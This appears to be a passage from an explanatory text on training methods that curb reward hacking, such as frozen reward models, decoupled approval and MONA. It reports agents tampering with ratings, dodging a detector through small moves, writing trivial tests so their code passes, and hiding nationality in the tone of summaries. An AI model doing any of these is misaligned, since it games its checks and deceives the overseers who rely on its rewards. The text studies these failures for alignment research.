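Engineers can also keep the objective the same and change how they train the agent. They control when people give ratings, which actions people judge, and whether an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. An agent gains by steering feedback toward easy goals only if its actions affect the feedback and training then rewards it for the result, so engineers can try to prevent either condition.

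### Freezing the reward model

The simplest arrangement is to collect all the ratings first, fit a reward model and never update it. A policy can't influence ratings that people gave before it existed, but nobody corrects the reward model as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that training shifts the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the original data, and the reward model may be inaccurate on those answers even if it was accurate before.

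Training also selects the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. A policy that picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers will then pick one that is overrated by about 2.5 points on average.

Engineers can reduce this problem by collecting new ratings and refitting the model, but this may give the policy some influence over its reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measured the benefit on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Over successive rounds, the reward models matched the true preferences more closely and the policies exploited them less, but each round helped less than the one before. Restarting from the original policy each time was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies started from other points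 often failed to recover from early mistakes.

More recent evidence suggests that refitting is not always enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits that had emerged did not prevent reward hacking, and its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A system called Dynalize worked better. It keeps the reward model but adds penalties, which it discovers and updates while the policy trains. Without the penalties, the habits spread to most responses and to the models' reasoning, which the reward model didn't score directly. But Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared.

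### Repairing overrated behaviour

Engineers can also write a reward function themselves and use feedback to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this by adding a learned correction $g$ to the written function. In each round, people compare what the current policy does with what a reference policy does, and the engineers refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

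One of their examples is a fleet of self-driving cars on a motorway. The written reward is average speed, so the cars learn to block a slip road and stop other vehicles from joining. Suppose this earns 10 and letting the vehicles join earns 6, but people prefer the second. The correction could add more than 4 points to the second or subtract more than 4 from the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour subtraction by fitting $g$ to minimise

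$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{agree}}\,[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2] + \lambda_2\,\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{conflict}}\,[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2]$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward predicts people's choices, and each $\tau$ is a record of one run. The second term discourages changes where the written reward already matches people's choices. Where it doesn't, the third term discourages changes to the reward of the run people preferred, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other run. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time in case the written reward was wrong in some other way.

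In four simulated tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried by the end of training. Rewards learned from scratch were often unstable, and performance sometimes fell as people supplied more comparisons. But freezing the repaired function was not always safe. In a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient, training longer against the frozen function eventually made the results worse.

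Lowering overrated rewards should help when a goal looks easy only because its reward is too high. But in these experiments a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the agent could not influence them. If the cars could persuade people to prefer a blocked slip road, the same method would learn a reward that includes that preference.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

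Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It may change the user's preferences to make them "easier to satisfy", for example by making the user more inclined to give high ratings. They propose separating the action the agent takes from the action a person judges.

At each step, the training program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and a person rates the other by how good its long-term consequences seem. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely. If the agent tampers with the ratings, it changes the score of whichever action the program happened to draw to be rated.

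Suppose the photo assistant is equally likely to ask its owner a neutral question, which the owner would rate 6, or to alter the file of ratings, which the owner would rate 1. Altering the file adds 10 to the next rating.

| Action judged | Owner's rating | Average recorded if it is the action taken | Average recorded if drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question | 6 | 6 | 11 |
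| Alter the ratings | 1 | 11 | 6 |

When the owner judges the action the assistant took, tampering looks 5 points better than the neutral question. If the program separately draws an action for the owner to judge, the assistant alters the file half the time, whichever action is drawn. This raises both actions' averages by 5 points, so the neutral question keeps its 5-point lead.

More generally, let $\delta(k)$ be the person's true approval of the judged action $k$, let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds, and let $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ be the change to the policy's parameters that would make $k$ more likely. The average update is

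$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last term splits into two averages because the action taken, which determines $c$, is independent of $k$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi(k)$ is zero because the action probabilities always sum to one. The tampering term therefore disappears, and on average the policy learns as if nobody had tampered.

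This proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is too strong for many real situations. Some actions may specifically raise their own ratings. If altering the file added 20 points only to its own ratings, its average rating would be $1+20p$, where $p$ is how often the assistant does it. This exceeds 6 once $p$ is above 25%, so training would discourage tampering while it was rare but reinforce it once it was common.

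Steering towards an easy goal also tends to break this assumption. If the assistant persuades its owner to want sorting, the ratings for sorting rise but those for captions don't. Decoupling gives the assistant no credit for the persuasion unless the owner comes to approve of the persuasion too. But later training will use the changed ratings, so the assistant may end up with the easier goal anyway.

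Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Policy-gradient methods, unlike Q-learning, adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
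| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% suggests how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval and looking only one step ahead. Decoupling then removed more than half of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

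These agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when raters approve of the wrong actions. Other approval-based systems have learned simple video-game tasks from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the method might need far fewer ratings than this experiment used. But decoupling makes each judgement harder, because people have to imagine the results of an action the agent doesn't take.

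Later work has used looser kinds of separation. *DeepInnovator* (2026) trains a model to develop research ideas, using a second model to suggest improvements and a third to decide the reward. The research model therefore gains nothing by echoing the second model's suggestions. But the third model judges text that the research model wrote, so the research model can still benefit from influencing its judge.

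### Giving credit for one step only

In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, agents that received approval for their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks, but they did not go looking for them. Their training gave an action no credit for anything that happened later. *MONA* develops this approach, with an agent that maximises only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

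One of the paper's experiments closely resembles a learner choosing an easy goal. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns more reward when it passes more of those tests. An evaluator scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 1, and the model's code would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so writing trivial tests earns 2 in total and writing thorough ones earns 1.6. If the tests are rewarded only with the evaluator's score, both sets earn 1, and the model gains nothing from writing tests that its code can easily pass.

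With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model that received credit for one step at a time earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models would normally learn to write such tests.

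In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality, but made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One-step credit prevented this, provided that the researchers' approval didn't depend on results. When a frozen model made the decisions instead and the researchers based their approval on the outcome, the first model learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. Freezing the model that decides therefore doesn't help if the agent can find out what affects its decisions.

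The approval also has to be good enough to learn from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the original paper's third task, in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none with one-step credit and accurate approval. When Heath replaced the accurate approval with a learned version, the agent in the best run still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under accurate approval. This was a small pilot with little training, and the absence of cheating may partly reflect how little the agent had learned to do.

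Even with accurate approval, the agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. *MONA* cites AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but was brilliant. The method also doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Engineers can make the steps shorter, but then the overseer has to do more of the planning. *MONA* did not recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, because the harm they could do was still limited.

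### Discounting uncertain rewards

Some methods let the agent plan ahead but reduce any reward that looks unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda D}, \qquad D = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}+\sigma_{\text{raters}}}{2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of several learned estimates of the action's value, $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is how much those estimates disagree, $\sigma_{\text{raters}}$ is how much human raters disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the discount. The main experiments gave the two disagreements equal weight, as here, and set $\lambda$ to 2, so the agent divides the average by one plus the two disagreements.

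Singha tested the rule in grid worlds containing traps, which gave the agent 4 points even though the designer didn't want it to go there. On the largest grid, the rule cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. On the smallest grid, average visits fell from 16.2 to 9 when the rule used only the raters' disagreement, to 4 when it used only the model's, and to about zero when it used both.

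These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The raters were simulated, and Singha made one of them especially inconsistent at the traps, which gave the rule a signal that real raters might not provide. It is also unclear how well the agent performed the task. On the smallest grid, its average true return was −4.0, what it would get by walking for 40 steps without reaching the goal. But its average observed return was 9.1, about what it would get by going straight to the goal. Singha also warns that a high $\lambda$ can make the agent too cautious to reach the goal efficiently.

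The discount depends on disagreement, not on how easy a goal is to satisfy. Suppose captions are worth 12 to the photo assistant's owner and sorting is worth 10. People often disagree about what makes a good caption but can easily check dates, so the disagreements add up to 1 for captions and 0.2 for sorting. The discounted scores are

$$\frac{12}{1+1}=6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10}{1+0.2}\approx 8.3$$

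The assistant therefore switches to sorting, which is easier, although captions are worth more. Hard goals may often be discounted like this, because the agent has seen fewer successful attempts and people find the results harder to judge. An easy goal is not discounted if everyone approves of it, even mistakenly. The rule could even give an agent a new reason to steer, because it could raise its score by choosing raters who agree with one another.

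The formula also works as intended only when values are positive. If an action has an expected value of −4 and the disagreements add up to 1, its discounted score is −2, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. A pessimistic rule that subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty avoids this problem, but it still penalises captions more than sorting when people disagree more about captions.

### Independent labels and varied respondents

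A more direct safeguard is to have someone other than the agent choose the questions and who answers them. The agent in Cake or Death could then no longer seek out the one person who would say "death". Engineers also need independent ratings to check for rigging.

Such checks can require a lot of resources. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several ways to reduce reward hacking in a language model, and all of them needed some access to the true reward or to whether the model had cheated. When engineers can check the data once in advance, the least resource-intensive option was to filter the examples used to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which kept cheating close to zero throughout training. Where that isn't possible, the paper recommends penalising cheating during training. In one model, stronger penalties also reduced cheating on two other sets of programming problems, from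 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

Using several respondents helps most when they make different mistakes. If a misleading answer has a 20% chance of fooling each of five people independently, it will fool a majority only about 6% of the time. But if the same flattery works on all of them or none, five people are no better than one. A designer therefore needs people who differ in what persuades them, not just more people.

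Each measure leaves the agent some way to influence what it learns:

| Measure | Can the agent gain by choosing questions? | Can it gain by shaping evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | No | No, but it can exploit errors in the model |
| Repair by feedback | Possibly, because its behaviour affects what people compare | Yes, if it can influence the raters |
| Decoupled approval | No, but actions it rarely considers rarely get judged | Yes, if tampering favours particular actions |
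| One-step credit | Only if the benefit comes within the step | Only if the benefit comes within the step |
| Uncertainty discount | Yes, by finding raters who agree | Yes, if the false evidence is consistent |
| Independent labels | No | Only if people are judging its own work |

None of these measures stops an agent from reading a vague instruction in the way it can most easily satisfy. It can do that in a single step, without asking anyone or altering any evidence, and raters who don't know what the instruction meant may reward the result. Engineers could ask the person who gave the instruction to write down what they meant before the agent starts. If the photo assistant's owner has written that "get the photos ready" means adding captions, a rater can give a low score to a collection that is well sorted but has no captions.
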